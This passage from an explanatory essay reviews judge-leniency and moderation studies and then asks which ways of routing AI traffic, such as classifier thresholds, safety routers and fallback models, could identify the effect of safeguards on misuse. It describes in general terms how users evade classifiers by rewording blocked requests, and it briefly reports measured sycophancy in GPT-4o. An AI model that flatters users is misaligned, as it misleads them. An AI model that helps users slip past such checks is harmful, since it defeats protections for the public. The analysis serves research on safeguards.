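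None of these studies shows how much each explanation contributes to the gap between Norway and Texas. Roodman's review also gives reason to doubt some of the estimates. It reanalysed eight studies of incarceration and crime, including several that did not use judge assignment, and found significant statistical problems in seven. In four cases the reanalysis led to a major reinterpretation. Roodman's best estimate of the overall effect of additional incarceration on crime in the United States was zero. The review was written for the Open Philanthropy Project, which was funding efforts to reduce incarceration at the time.

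### When a judge makes several decisions

An early judge study from Minnesota shows most plainly how the exclusion restriction can fail. In 1982, judges in Hennepin County agreed to jail all first-time drunk drivers for two days, but not all of them kept to it. Martin, Annan and Forst compared a judge who jailed nearly everyone with one who jailed almost nobody, and found little difference in drunk-driving convictions over the next two years. But according to Roodman, the judge who avoided jail fined 110 of 185 defendants more than $200, while the other judge fined only seven that much. Jail may have had no effect, or the fines may have matched its effect. With only two judges, the data can't distinguish these explanations.

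In Hennepin County the judge who was lenient on jail was strict on fines. Elsewhere the same judge may be strict in several ways at once, for example by jailing more people and also giving them longer terms. The invented court from the previous section shows what this does to an estimate. The strict judge's defendants had 300 rearrests and the lenient judge's had 340, which gave an effect of −20 percentage points. Suppose the strict judge also keeps people in jail longer, and that this leads to 20 additional rearrests among the 400 defendants whom both judges would detain. The strict judge's total rises to 320, and the estimate becomes

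(32% − 34%) / (60% − 40%) = −10 percentage points

The effect of detention on the compliers is still −20. The estimate is wrong by half because the choice of judge now affects the outcomes of people whose detention it doesn't change.

Random assignment to trial judges is especially likely to violate exclusion because they make so many decisions. In Harris County, one judge usually handles a case from start to finish, and each courtroom has its own team of three prosecutors, who affect plea bargains. The courtrooms differed in their use of probation (F statistics of 19 for felonies and 26 for misdemeanours) at least as much as in their use of jail. They also differed in convictions, fines and the length of sentences. Assignment to a courtroom therefore changes several parts of a defendant's punishment at once, as assignment to a stricter classifier would change several things for an AI user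 if it came with other changes.

A bail judge makes fewer decisions. In Miami, the hearing usually takes place within a day of the arrest, and the court assigns the trial judge separately, so defendants who get a strict bail judge are no more likely to get a strict trial judge. But a bail judge may still do more than detain or release people. In Philadelphia, the magistrates who set bail also decide whether a defendant qualifies for a court-appointed lawyer, which could affect the verdict whether or not the defendant is in jail. The lawyer is therefore a separate treatment, unlike a guilty plea entered to get out of jail, which results from detention and is part of its effect.

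Researchers have tried several remedies:

- They can test for average exclusion, though only with decisions that the court records.
- They can look for a court in which the judge has less to decide. Schanzenbach and Roach (2015), in *The Effect of Prison Sentence Length on Recidivism*, used a Seattle courthouse that assigns a sentencing judge at random after an offender has pleaded guilty. The draw can't affect whether the person is convicted, though the judge may still choose among different punishments.
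- They can estimate the effects of several punishments together, using the judges as instruments for all of them. Mueller-Smith did this with every sentencing decision in the data.

Estimating several effects at once works well if each punishment has the same effect on everyone. If effects vary, the method also requires judges to disagree in very particular ways, and few courts are likely to meet that requirement. Chyn and colleagues give an example with three judges who can impose probation, a fine or community service. The second judge can differ from the first only by fining some of the people the first would put on probation, and the third can differ from the first only by giving some people in that same group community service. If the first judge would fine someone the third would give community service, the method may no longer produce a meaningful average.

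Roodman used a related test on Green and Winik's data. If the nine calendars affected rearrest only through prison and probation, and those effects were constant, the calendars should give compatible estimates. The estimates agreed poorly (p = 0.09, or 0.04 with two-stage least squares), mainly because of two calendars. Allowing these two to affect rearrest directly cut the estimated effect of prison by a third and greatly increased that of probation, although neither effect was statistically significant. The disagreement could be due to chance, or the judges on those calendars may have done something that is missing from the data.

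The problem is more serious for some treatments than for others. In *Conviction, Incarceration and Policy*, Kamat, Norris and Pecenco (2024) found that in their data on misdemeanour defendants, the standard method would greatly overstate how much a conviction increases later crime. When they used judge assignment to study incarceration instead, the violations of exclusion and monotonicity were small.

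### Judges who are strict about different crimes

Mueller-Smith also found violations of monotonicity in Harris County, where a judge might be hard on drug offenders and easy on property offenders. Suppose that one judge jails 70% of drug defendants and 30% of property defendants, and that another jails 40% of each. If the two kinds of case are equally common, the first judge is stricter overall, jailing 50% of defendants, but the second is more likely to jail a property defendant. Ranking the judges by their overall jailing rate, the usual measure of strictness, therefore gives the wrong order for property cases, which are half of the total.

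Mueller-Smith addressed this by letting each courtroom's strictness vary with the type of crime and the defendant's characteristics. In the example, this would compare the judges' rates on drug cases (70% and 40%) separately from their rates on property cases (30% and 40%). This approach helps only with differences that appear in the records. It also divides the cases into smaller groups, which can bring back the bias that arises when each measure of strictness is based on few decisions.

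Average monotonicity, the weaker assumption described earlier, allows some disagreement of this kind, but whether it holds can depend on which judges are in the sample. Chyn and colleagues show this with four imaginary bail judges who have equal caseloads and detain 55%, 50%, 10% and 0% of defendants. The 55% and 10% judges discriminate against a minority group and detain all its members, even those without a criminal record. For a minority defendant without a record, the two judges who would detain have an average detention rate of 32.5% and the two who would release average 25%, so average monotonicity holds. Without the 55% judge, the only one who would detain this defendant has a rate of 10%, while the other two still average 25%, so the assumption fails. Researchers routinely drop judges with few cases, so they could cause such a failure without noticing.

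In the Miami data, Chyn and colleagues checked whether defendants in seven subgroups were more likely to be released if they drew a judge who was more lenient overall. The estimated relationship was positive in all seven, which is consistent with average monotonicity, but the check was not very informative for defendants charged with violent crimes. A judge whose overall release rate was 10 percentage points higher was only 0.7 points more likely to release them, with a standard error of 1.1 points, so the true relationship could be negative. Sigstad's 2023 study of judicial panels, mentioned earlier, also shows that judges often violate strict monotonicity and that the standard tests have difficulty detecting this.

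### Testing the assumptions together

In 2023, Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie published a test of strict exclusion and strict monotonicity that uses the graph of judges described earlier. For bail, each dot shows a judge's release rate and the conviction rate of that judge's defendants. Suppose one judge releases 50% of defendants and has a conviction rate of 60%, while another releases 52% and has a conviction rate of 55%. The Wald ratio is −5/2, which would mean release lowers the chance of conviction by 250 percentage points. No effect can be larger than 100 points, so if the gap isn't due to chance, the judges must differ in some way other than their release rates.

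The test fits a flexible curve through the dots and checks that the curve is never steeper than the largest possible effect and that the dots are no further from the curve than chance would explain. The second check applies because equally lenient judges should have similar outcomes.

The Miami data failed this test at the 1% level because the dots were too scattered, which could happen if either assumption were false. Chyn and colleagues then relied on the weaker versions of both. The subgroup check gave some support for average monotonicity. They could not test average exclusion, which their estimate of 43 points depends on, because they had no data on the judges' other decisions.

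A data set can also pass the test while violating the assumptions. Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design*, point out that the test looks at the average outcome for all of a judge's defendants, in which two violations can cancel out. They examine detained and released defendants separately. The following invented figures, for two judges with 1,000 defendants each, show why this matters:

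| | Detained and later rearrested | Released and later rearrested | All rearrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge (detains 400) | 200 | 140 | 340 |
| Strict judge (detains 600) | 180 | 120 | 300 |

The totals are the same as in the original example and again give an effect of −20 points, which is possible. But under the assumptions, the strict judge detains the same kinds of people as the lenient judge, plus 200 more. Apart from chance, the number of people detained and later rearrested should therefore be at least as high under the strict judge as under the lenient one, but it is 180 under the strict judge and 200 under the lenient one. Taken literally, the figures imply that −10% of the compliers would be rearrested after detention. With enough cases to rule out chance, this would prove that at least one assumption is false.

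The new test checks this for all levels of strictness. As judges become stricter, the share of all defendants who are detained and have a given outcome must never fall, and the share who are released and have that outcome must never rise. Coulibaly and colleagues prove that the test is "sharp", meaning that these conditions use all the information in the data that could contradict random assignment, exclusion and monotonicity. Passing the test doesn't prove the assumptions, because some violations can't be detected from the data.

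The sharp test has its biggest advantage when the outcome has no natural limits, as with earnings, because the older test then has no obvious maximum effect to check against. Coulibaly and colleagues simulated 20 judges who influenced such an outcome directly, which violates exclusion. With 2,000 cases, the sharp test detected the violation in 90% of samples. The older test never detected it when they set the maximum effect to the full range of outcomes in the sample. Assuming a smaller maximum makes the older test more sensitive, but it can then reject valid designs. In a simulation with a yes-or-no outcome and no violations, the older test with a maximum of 40 points rejected the design in every sample of at least 1,000 cases.

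### The Philadelphia bail data

Coulibaly and colleagues then applied both tests to data from a 2018 study in which Megan Stevenson found that pretrial detention increases the likelihood of conviction by 13%. The data cover 331,971 criminal cases in Philadelphia and eight bail magistrates, whose rotating shifts made assignment close to random. Each p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a violation at least as large as the one in the data if all the assumptions hold. The two versions of the older test differ in how they fit the curve.

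| Cases | Older test, nonparametric | Older test, semiparametric | Sharp test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 0.056 | 0.114 | 0.821 |
| Aggravated assault | 0.996 | 0.015 | 0.913 |
| Robbery | 1.000 | 0.109 | 0.033 |
| Drug sale | 0.116 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Drug possession | 0.929 | 0.610 | below 0.001 |

At the usual 5% level, the sharp test rejects the assumptions for robbery, drug sales and drug possession. The older test rejects them only for assault, and only in one version. The robbery result is much weaker than the two drug results, since a p-value of 0.033 is not very surprising when researchers test four types of crime. But the sharp test's controls for year, month and day of the week are valid only if these have additive effects on conviction, and an error in that assumption could also cause a rejection.

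The sharp test finds no violation when it combines all cases, but the assumptions could still fail for the city as a whole. Exclusion and strict monotonicity must hold for every defendant, so if they fail among people accused of selling drugs, they fail in any sample that includes those people. Combining the cases only makes the failure harder to detect. Coulibaly and colleagues conclude that researchers should control for the type of crime. Stevenson's estimate might still be valid as an average under the weaker assumptions, which the sharp test doesn't check.

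## Social media studies of moderation and later rule-breaking

Social media moderation is more like blocking a request than a prison term is. Platforms delete posts, warn the people who wrote them and keep recording what those people do next. No randomly assigned judge decides which posts to delete, so researchers have relied on cutoffs in a classifier's score, on delays before moderators act, and on randomly choosing which posts to report. Their results seem to conflict. Deleting comments reduced later rule-breaking on Facebook and on one Reddit forum, but hiding comments on Facebook had no detectable effect, and reporting hateful tweets to Twitter did not change what the users who wrote them posted afterwards.

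### A cutoff in place of a judge

Facebook uses a classifier to enforce its policy against violence and incitement. The classifier scores each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break the rules. Above one threshold, Facebook hides the comment, so other people see it only if they change a setting to show all comments. Above a higher threshold, Facebook deletes the comment and warns its author. An author with a recent violation also can't post for the next 24 hours.

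Comments just above Facebook's deletion threshold are almost the same as comments just below it, so if the users who wrote them go on to behave differently, the likeliest reason is that Facebook treated them differently. The same isn't true far from the threshold, where comments above it are worse than comments below it and the users who wrote them probably differ too. Comparing cases just above and just below a cutoff is called a *regression discontinuity design*. It doesn't need random assignment, only that people on either side of the cutoff and close to it are alike on average.

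The design is "sharp" if everything above the cutoff gets the treatment and nothing below it does. On Facebook it is "fuzzy", because some comments below the threshold are deleted after user reports and other systems exempt some comments above it. Which side of the threshold a comment falls on therefore serves as the instrument, like the random assignment of a judge, and the estimate is another Wald ratio.

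Suppose that Facebook deletes 10% of comments just below the threshold and 60% of those just above it. Suppose also that over the next week, authors just below commit 0.23 further violations on average and authors just above commit 0.17. (Apart from the 0.23, these figures are invented.) Then

effect of deletion = (0.17 − 0.23) / (60% − 10%) = −0.12 violations per author

The compliers here are the authors of comments that Facebook deletes only because the score falls on the upper side of the threshold.

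Hardly any comments score exactly at the threshold, so researchers fit a line to the outcomes on each side and measure the gap between the lines at the threshold. Using a wider range of scores gives them more data but brings in comments that are less alike. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues started with comments within 0.05 of a threshold, gave the closest ones the most weight, and chose the range that should minimise the total error. Slightly different ranges gave similar results.

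The researchers also checked whether commenters just above and just below the threshold were comparable. If commenters could see their scores, some might reword a comment until it fell below the threshold, leaving the less careful commenters above it. Comments would then pile up just below the threshold, but the researchers found no such pile-up. Users of an AI model might well produce one, because they can rephrase a blocked request many times. The researchers then repeated the analysis using commenters' behaviour *before* the comment, which deletion can't have affected. For first-time offenders, the "effect" on violations in the previous week was 0.013, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.035.

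### What deleting and hiding comments did

The study covers 412 million comments that 1.3 million American adults wrote in the summer of 2022. For each author, the researchers took the first comment near a threshold and counted later comments and violations, meaning comments that Facebook hid or deleted. First-time offenders just below the deletion threshold averaged 13 comments and 0.23 violations over the next seven days. The table gives the estimated effects per author, with 95% intervals in brackets.

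| What Facebook did | Days | Change in violations | Change in comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted, first-time offender | 7 | −0.117 (−0.151 to −0.084) | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) |
| Deleted, first-time offender | 28 | −0.192 (−0.291 to −0.092) | −2.0 (−10.1 to 6.1) |
| Deleted, repeat offender | 7 | −0.107 (−0.187 to −0.027) | −3.4 (−8.4 to 1.6) |
| Deleted, repeat offender | 28 | −0.277 (−0.483 to −0.072) | −9.8 (−42.0 to 22.3) |
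| Hid, first-time offender | 7 | 0.007 (−0.011 to 0.026) | −0.6 (−1.4 to 0.3) |
| Hid, first-time offender | 28 | 0.032 (−0.007 to 0.071) | −0.4 (−6.1 to 5.4) |

In the first week, deletion cut first-time offenders' violations by about half and their commenting by about a third. If the share of comments that broke the rules had stayed the same, the drop in commenting alone would have prevented about 0.08 violations per author, roughly two thirds of the total effect.

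Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules but not from commenting, because the effect on violations lasted through the four weeks while the effect on comments faded. The lasting effect on violations is well supported, but the return to normal commenting is less certain because the 28-day interval includes a loss of ten comments per author. The figures are also running totals, and about 60% of the 28-day reduction in violations had already happened by day seven, although this comparison is rough because the 28-day sample is much smaller.

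The count of violations comes from Facebook's own enforcement, so a user who learned to make the same threat in words that the classifier missed would appear to have stopped breaking the rules.

The seven-day estimate for hiding uses more than 700,000 first-time offenders, enough to rule out a reduction of more than 0.011 violations per author, about a tenth of the effect of deletion. But it applies only to comments near the lower threshold, which are milder, so hiding might have more effect on people who write worse comments.

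The deletion estimate compares deletion with hiding rather than with doing nothing, because Facebook normally hides comments that score just below the deletion threshold. If hiding worse comments does discourage their authors, the full effect of deletion is larger than the estimate in the table.

Deletion also changed how other people behaved. In threads with 20 or fewer comments at the time, deleting a comment led to 13 fewer later comments and 0.95 fewer later violations, compared with averages of 28 and 1.5 just below the threshold. The drop in violations was still 0.88 when the original author's comments were left out. Facebook gave other users no sign that it had deleted anything, so fear of punishment can't explain this. They probably had less to argue about. In longer threads, the estimates were too imprecise to show whether deletion had an effect.

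An experiment supports this explanation. In *Toxic content and user engagement on social media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic content from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those users' own posts became less toxic.

### Delays before a moderator acts

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Volunteer moderators removed 22,788 comments by hand between January 2015 and March 2018. They usually replied in public to explain the reason and how to appeal. A user's third removal within six months leads to a temporary ban.

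In *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) first compared people's last ten comments before the offending one with their first ten after its removal. After the removal, people broke fewer rules, swore less, changed more minds and commented more often. But their rate of violations had been climbing beforehand, so the removal may have come when a bad mood was at its worst, and they might have improved anyway.

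To separate the removal from the mood, the researchers used the fact that moderators are slow. About 40% of removals took more than two hours, and some people kept commenting in the meantime. Suppose that Ann posts a rude comment at noon and a moderator removes it at 3:00. Ben posts a rude comment at noon on another day, and a moderator removes it at 3:20. Both also comment at 2:00 and again at 3:10. By 3:10 each has had the same time to cool down, but only Ann knows about a removal. The effect of removal is then

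(Ann at 3:10 − Ann at 2:00) − (Ben at 3:10 − Ben at 2:00)

averaged over many such pairs. The researchers call this the *delayed feedback* design. It assumes that the exact delay has nothing to do with how the person would have behaved, and choosing pairs with similar delays makes this more plausible.

The researchers found support for only one of their four hypotheses, that removal reduced the chance that the person's next comment would break the rules. This held both in the same discussion (1,139 pairs) and in other discussions (775 pairs). They found no good evidence that removal reduced toxic language, made people more persuasive or increased their engagement. The result depended heavily on the matched comparison group, since an early version of the analysis without it had shown an eventual *increase* in violations.

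The surviving result is only moderately strong. It is significant at the 5% level but not at 1%, and the researchers tested seven measures of behaviour in two settings. If all fourteen tests were independent and removal did nothing, at least one would be significant about half the time. The result appears in both settings, which makes it more convincing. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the study as exploratory.

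It also covers only one comment after the removal, by people active enough to post again before the moderator arrived. It leaves out people who left the forum or opened a new account, and people with a removed comment were somewhat more likely than others to leave. Moderators' habits could also explain part of the effect, because a moderator who removes one comment may look through the person's other recent comments, and would catch those already posted but not one written after the removal.

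The design works only if the delay is close to random. Li, Kocielnik and colleagues (2024) used much longer delays in *Online Moderation in Competitive Action Games*, a study of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare II*. They compared players whom moderators punished on the day of a report with players who went unpunished for at least a week. Moderation reduced disruptive behaviour by up to 70% and matches played per day by up to 12%.

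Moderators may have dealt with the most blatant cases first, though. The researchers adjusted for nine statistics about how people play, such as their accuracy and the distance they travel in a match, but none describes the offence. Some penalties also restrict a player's features, for example by muting their voice in public chat. A muted player will get fewer reports for abusive language even if they are no less inclined to abuse others.

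### Random reports on Twitter

Only one of these studies randomised something that affects whether a platform removes a post. *The Economics of Content Moderation* (Jiménez-Durán, 2021) used 6,148 tweets, each by a different author, collected in July and August 2020. About 98% contained a slur about disability, and the rest contained a term that Holocaust deniers use. The day after each tweet appeared, a computerised coin flip determined whether it was reported to Twitter for hateful conduct.

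Within three weeks, Twitter had removed 3.5% of the tweets in the reported group and 2.1% of the others. Over those weeks, the share of users' tweets that were hateful was less than 2% lower in the reported group, a difference well within chance. Users in the reported group were no less likely to repeat the slur, and they didn't spend significantly less time on Twitter. Their posts were less hateful for the first few days, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the three weeks.

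At first sight this contradicts the Facebook study. But reporting raised the removal rate by only 1.4 percentage points, so at least 98% of the authors had the same outcome for their tweet whether or not someone reported it. With about 3,000 authors in each group, an experiment can usually detect a difference of about 0.07 standard deviations. If removal was the only thing that reports changed, it would have had to shift the affected authors' behaviour by about

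0.07 / 0.014 = 5 standard deviations

for the experiment to notice. Facebook's deletions reduced violations over the first week by 0.11 standard deviations. If removals on Twitter had worked equally well, the reported group would have differed from the other by about 0.0015 standard deviations, far too little to detect. The experiment therefore shows that *reporting* such tweets barely changes their authors' behaviour on average. It says little about what a removal does to the person who experiences it.

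Dividing the effect of assignment by the first stage would not isolate the effect of removal, because Twitter also imposed sanctions that outsiders can't see. It told Jiménez-Durán that 270 of the reported accounts had broken its rules, but he could find no removal, suspension or reduced visibility for 114 of them. Twitter may have locked some of the accounts temporarily. If so, reports affected authors in ways other than removal, which violates the exclusion restriction. He therefore reported the effect of assignment instead of an effect of removal. The experiment would have had low power even with the hidden sanctions included. If reporting led to a sanction for one extra author in ten, each sanction would have had to change behaviour by 0.7 standard deviations for the experiment to detect it.

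Reports did seem to help the targets. Most of the tweets were replies, and when someone reported one, the recipient spent 10% more time posting and liking, or 13% more if the tweet attacked them. The attackers' behaviour had hardly changed, so Jiménez-Durán suggests that some targets had filed their own reports and heard back from Twitter.

His second experiment measured how much users value moderation, not whether they later broke rules. He told about 3,000 Twitter users that the platform sanctions either 3.6% or 9.1% of hateful tweets. Both figures are true but use different definitions of hate. Both groups wanted about $34 to give up social media for a week. Before hearing the figure, the median user had guessed 36%. If people who post hate also overestimate their chances of being caught, a sanction may give them little reason to fear being caught more than they already did.

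### Warnings to people looking for illegal material

Warnings are easier to randomise directly because nobody has to leave harmful content in place. Jeremy Prichard and colleagues tested warnings on people who tried to reach decoy pornographic websites that the researchers had set up.

One decoy site claimed to offer "barely legal" pornography. The researchers used this as a stand-in for child sexual abuse material for legal and ethical reasons, according to CrimeSolutions, a US government site that reviews crime-prevention programmes. *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users Attempting to Access "Barely Legal" Pornography* (2022) reports that 419 people went either straight to the decoy's landing page or first to one of four warnings. The warnings mentioned harm to viewers, harm to victims, police being able to trace visitors, or the possibility that the material was illegal. Between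 38% and 52% of those who saw a warning turned back, compared with 27% of those who didn't.

The second decoy offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Prichard, Scanlan, Krone and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, randomly assigned 528 men aged 18 to 32. Without a warning, 60% tried to enter. The share was 43% among men who saw a written warning that it is illegal to share sexual images of people who appear to be under 18, and 38% among men who saw the warning with an animation.

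These trials are the clearest evidence that a short automated message can stop some people from doing what they set out to do. But they measure only one click, made moments after the warning. A man who turned back may have given up or searched for another site. The trials also used a proxy for images of abuse, so they can't show whether a warning would have the same effect on someone looking for those images.

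A longer-running trial sent warnings to players whom a risk-assessment system had flagged for possible online grooming. According to *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users*, the messages lowered sexual-abuse risks among female players. Since the messages were meant to protect potential victims as well as deter offenders, the reduction may not mean anyone offended less.

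### Eleven million removals without random assignment

The largest dataset, and the hardest to interpret, is from *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026). It covers 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025, involving 9.3 million users. Zhou and colleagues scored each user on *self-censorship* (posting much less after being moderated), *resistance* (being moderated again unusually often) and *compliance* (doing neither).

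Users moderated by a bot had the highest compliance scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.045 higher than users who heard from a moderator's personal account and 0.078 higher than users who heard from a shared team account. They were also the least likely to stop posting. The researchers suggest that an automated message feels impersonal and so less like a judgement. If so, this would be encouraging for AI companies, whose safeguards are nearly all automated.

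But bots and humans deal with different problems. About 55% of the bots' messages concerned account issues, such as an account that was too new or had too little "karma", the points Reddit users earn when others upvote them. These users have often done nothing wrong and will stop triggering the rule once their accounts are older. Harmful or illegal content accounted for only 0.5% of the bots' messages, compared with 4% of those from personal accounts and 7% from team accounts.

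The bots' advantage remained when the researchers looked at each type of violation separately, and it was largest for harmful content. Even there, bots may mostly catch violations that a simple rule can identify and leave the cases that need judgement to humans. Zhou and colleagues call their data a "quasi-natural experiment" but acknowledge that it can't establish causes. Users weren't assigned to bots or humans at random, or even approximately at random.

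The same problem affects its finding on severity. The average compliance score was 0.77 after moderation for harmful or illegal content and 0.88 after moderation for a formatting mistake. People who posted threats were probably more likely to break the rules again, whatever the moderators did.

### Why deletion worked and hiding did not

The Twitter result is compatible with the others, given its weak first stage. The gap between the Facebook estimates for deleting and hiding needs another explanation, because both estimates are precise.

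People may respond only to sanctions they notice. Facebook warned people when it deleted their comments, but those whose comments were hidden might never have found out. ChangeMyView's removals were public and usually came with an explanation, and the decoy sites' warnings were impossible to miss. If so, an AI refusal, which the user always sees, could have more effect than a silent switch to a weaker model.

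The Facebook data can't confirm this, however, because deletion differs from hiding in other ways besides the warning. Deletion removes the comment completely and brings its author closer to a suspension. It also has a higher score threshold, so it applies to worse comments. To isolate the effect of the warning, Facebook would have to delete comments with the same scores and warn only a random subset of their authors.

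Harsher sanctions may not work much better than mild ones. Repeat offenders on Facebook received a 24-hour suspension as well as a warning, and the researchers counted their violations only after the suspension ended. Their violations fell by 0.107 per person over seven days, about the same as the 0.117 for first-time offenders who received only a warning. But repeat offenders may be harder to deter, and the interval for them includes effects from a quarter to one and a half times as large.

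The studies also describe different people. The Facebook study covers people who wrote borderline comments, because Facebook would delete a flagrant threat at any reasonable threshold. The Twitter study covers people whose tweets the company would remove only if someone complained, and the ChangeMyView study covers regulars who stayed after a public rebuke. Few of these people are likely to have had a plan that depended on the content getting through. Someone whose angry comment is deleted can calm down and forget about it, but someone who needs working attack code still needs it after a refusal.

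## Which ways of routing AI traffic are close to random

An AI service can treat two similar users differently at several points. A request goes to one of many servers, one version of the safety classifier scores it, and one of several models answers it. Whether a researcher can learn anything from the resulting differences depends on how the service chooses the server, classifier version and model.

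| What decides the treatment | Example | What a comparison can identify |
|---|---|---|
| A random draw for each account | Half of all accounts get the stricter classifier for a month | The effect of being on that version, including effects that take weeks to appear |
| A random draw for each request | A load balancer spreads requests over servers that run different versions | The effect of one block on what the user does next |
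| The date of a release | A new version reaches accounts in stages | The effect while the release lasts, if the order is random |
| A score threshold | The service blocks every request that scores above a cutoff | The effect on users near the cutoff, if they can't adjust their scores |
| The content of the request | ChatGPT's safety router, Claude Fable 5's fallback | Nothing by itself, because the requests differed |
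| The user's own choice | Picking a model or paying for a plan | Nothing by itself, because the users differed |

### Draws by account, by request and by date

Randomly assigning each account to a classifier or model version is the closest match to a court that assigns judges by lot. The account stays on that version for the whole study, so its owner has time to give up, come back or change habits.

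Companies already use A/B tests to divide real traffic randomly between model versions. In early tests, OpenAI found that sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, was 69% lower in GPT-5's main model than in GPT-4o for free users and 75% lower for paying users. Those tests measured what the models wrote, so a study of later misuse would need the same kind of random split but would have to track what users did afterward.

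Load balancing is less useful because it can send each request from the same user to a different version. Suppose that half the servers run a strict classifier and half a lenient one, and that each request goes to a random server. A request that only the strict version would block gets through on the first attempt half the time, and within three attempts seven times out of eight. Over a month, heavy users also get about the same mixture of the two versions, so there is no strict group to compare with a lenient one. Researchers can still use the random assignment to study what people do in the minutes after a block, but only if the balancer picks servers at random. Many balancers instead assign requests by region or by how busy each server is.

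Companies often release new versions gradually. According to its release notes, for example, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra reaches accounts over time, and its availability depends on the user's plan, region and workspace settings. If the order of accounts is random, those still waiting are a good comparison group until they get the new version. But a release that takes ten days allows at most ten days of comparison, which is too short to show whether someone who gave up comes back a month later.

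If a company rolls out an update by plan, region or platform, the early and late groups differ from the start. Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier on its own apps before updating it on cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock, and people chatting in an app differ from companies building software on Bedrock. A researcher comparing the two groups would have to assume that misuse in both would have followed parallel trends without the update.

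### How rephrasing spoils a threshold comparison

Facebook's deletion threshold could serve as an experiment because comments just above it closely resembled those just below. AI classifiers have thresholds too. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which a cheap detector reads the model's internal activity during every answer. If the detector's score is high enough, a second classifier examines the exchange as well, and the system combines the two:

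final score = 0.55 × detector's score + 0.45 × second classifier's score

A researcher could compare users whose exchanges scored just above the cutoff for a block with those whose exchanges scored just below it. But a blocked user can reword the request and try again within seconds. Honest users also have reason to do this because of false positives, and Anthropic advises them in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* that editing a message before retrying often helps.

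To illustrate the damage, suppose that 1,000 users send a request that scores just below the classifier's cutoff, and another 1,000 send one that scores just above it and is blocked. In each group, 100 users are determined to misuse the service. Half of them will do so next month whatever the classifier does, compared with 1% of the other 900. Above the cutoff, the 900 ordinary users give up after being blocked, while the 100 determined users reword their requests until they score just below it.

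The log now contains 1,100 requests just below the cutoff, 200 of them from determined users. The later misuse rate is 9.9% for the senders of the 1,100 requests just below the cutoff and 5.9% for the senders of the 1,000 just above it, so the block appears to prevent misuse although it has prevented none. If each determined user had been blocked four more times just above the cutoff before getting through, the rate above it would have been 18.5%, and the block would appear to cause misuse.

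Using only each user's first request near the cutoff removes this distortion. It doesn't help with people who have learned from earlier blocks, or from a forum, which wording gets through, because their first request in the data is already reworded.

Some services also apply thresholds to whole accounts. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI's coding tool Codex rerouted suspicious requests to a model less capable at hacking, and after repeated flags it rerouted everything the account sent. Such a rule makes a poor natural experiment even if nobody tries to evade it. If the limit were five flags, the closest comparison group would be users with four, who may well differ from those with five.

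### Why the ChatGPT safety router and Fable 5's fallback are not lotteries

In the best-known examples of safety routing, the content of a request decides which model answers it, so people who picked the same model can get answers from different ones. This is not close to random assignment. If two users with the same settings and history send identical messages, the router should send both to the same model. If it sends them to different models, their requests must have differed, and that difference could explain what they do afterwards. Matching users on the topic of their requests doesn't solve this, because the more closely two requests match, the less often the router separates them, and perfectly matched requests would have no difference in routing to compare.

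OpenAI announced ChatGPT's safety router in September 2025, writing in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that conversations with signs of acute distress would go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the router works message by message and switches models only temporarily. OpenAI later sent these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, instead. Someone whose message shows acute distress differs from someone asking for a recipe in ways that strongly affect what each does next, so comparing the two would reveal little about the router's effect.

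A user's history can matter as well as the current message. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short model-written notes about worrying earlier conversations, for use in rare high-risk cases. Two people can then get different answers to the same message, but only because one has a more worrying history. A good record can also make the safeguards milder. OpenAI gives vetted cybersecurity defenders fewer classifier refusals, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "account trust signals" as one way to block fewer legitimate requests. Comparing users treated leniently with users treated strictly would make leniency look safe, because the company gave it to the people it trusted.

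Fable 5's fallback also depends on the content of requests. The classifiers check every request, and at launch they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Flagged biology requests now go to Claude Opus 5, and flagged hacking requests go to the older Opus 4.8. A notice explains the switch, and the conversation stays on the Opus model until the user changes it back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead, so what happens after a flag depends partly on the user's settings.

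The blocks closest to random are those triggered by text the user didn't write. The classifiers also scan files, search results and the model's memory of earlier chats. Suppose two students ask the same question, but the web search for one of them returns a page about toxins, which triggers a fallback. If the search engine returned that page at random, this would be a small randomized experiment. But search results usually depend on the wording, location and time of the search, so a researcher would have to show that none of these was related to later misuse.

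Users notice some switches and not others. ChatGPT's router changed models without notifying users, The Decoder reported. Fable 5 also launched with a hidden safeguard, which weakened answers about developing frontier AI models. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). After a backlash, Anthropic changed course, and such requests now fall back visibly. The Facebook results suggested that people react only to sanctions they notice, but comparing hidden and visible switches would not isolate the effect of the notice, because the users differ in other ways. The people who triggered ChatGPT's router were in distress, while those who triggered Fable 5's safeguards were asking about viruses or exploits.

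### When users pick the model themselves

People choose a model based on what they want from it, and they may also have paid for it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, the Max plan includes the Fable models as standard, while Pro subscribers pay for them by usage. If Fable users misused the service more often than Opus users, access to Fable might have led them to do so, or people planning serious misuse might have been more willing to pay for the most capable model.

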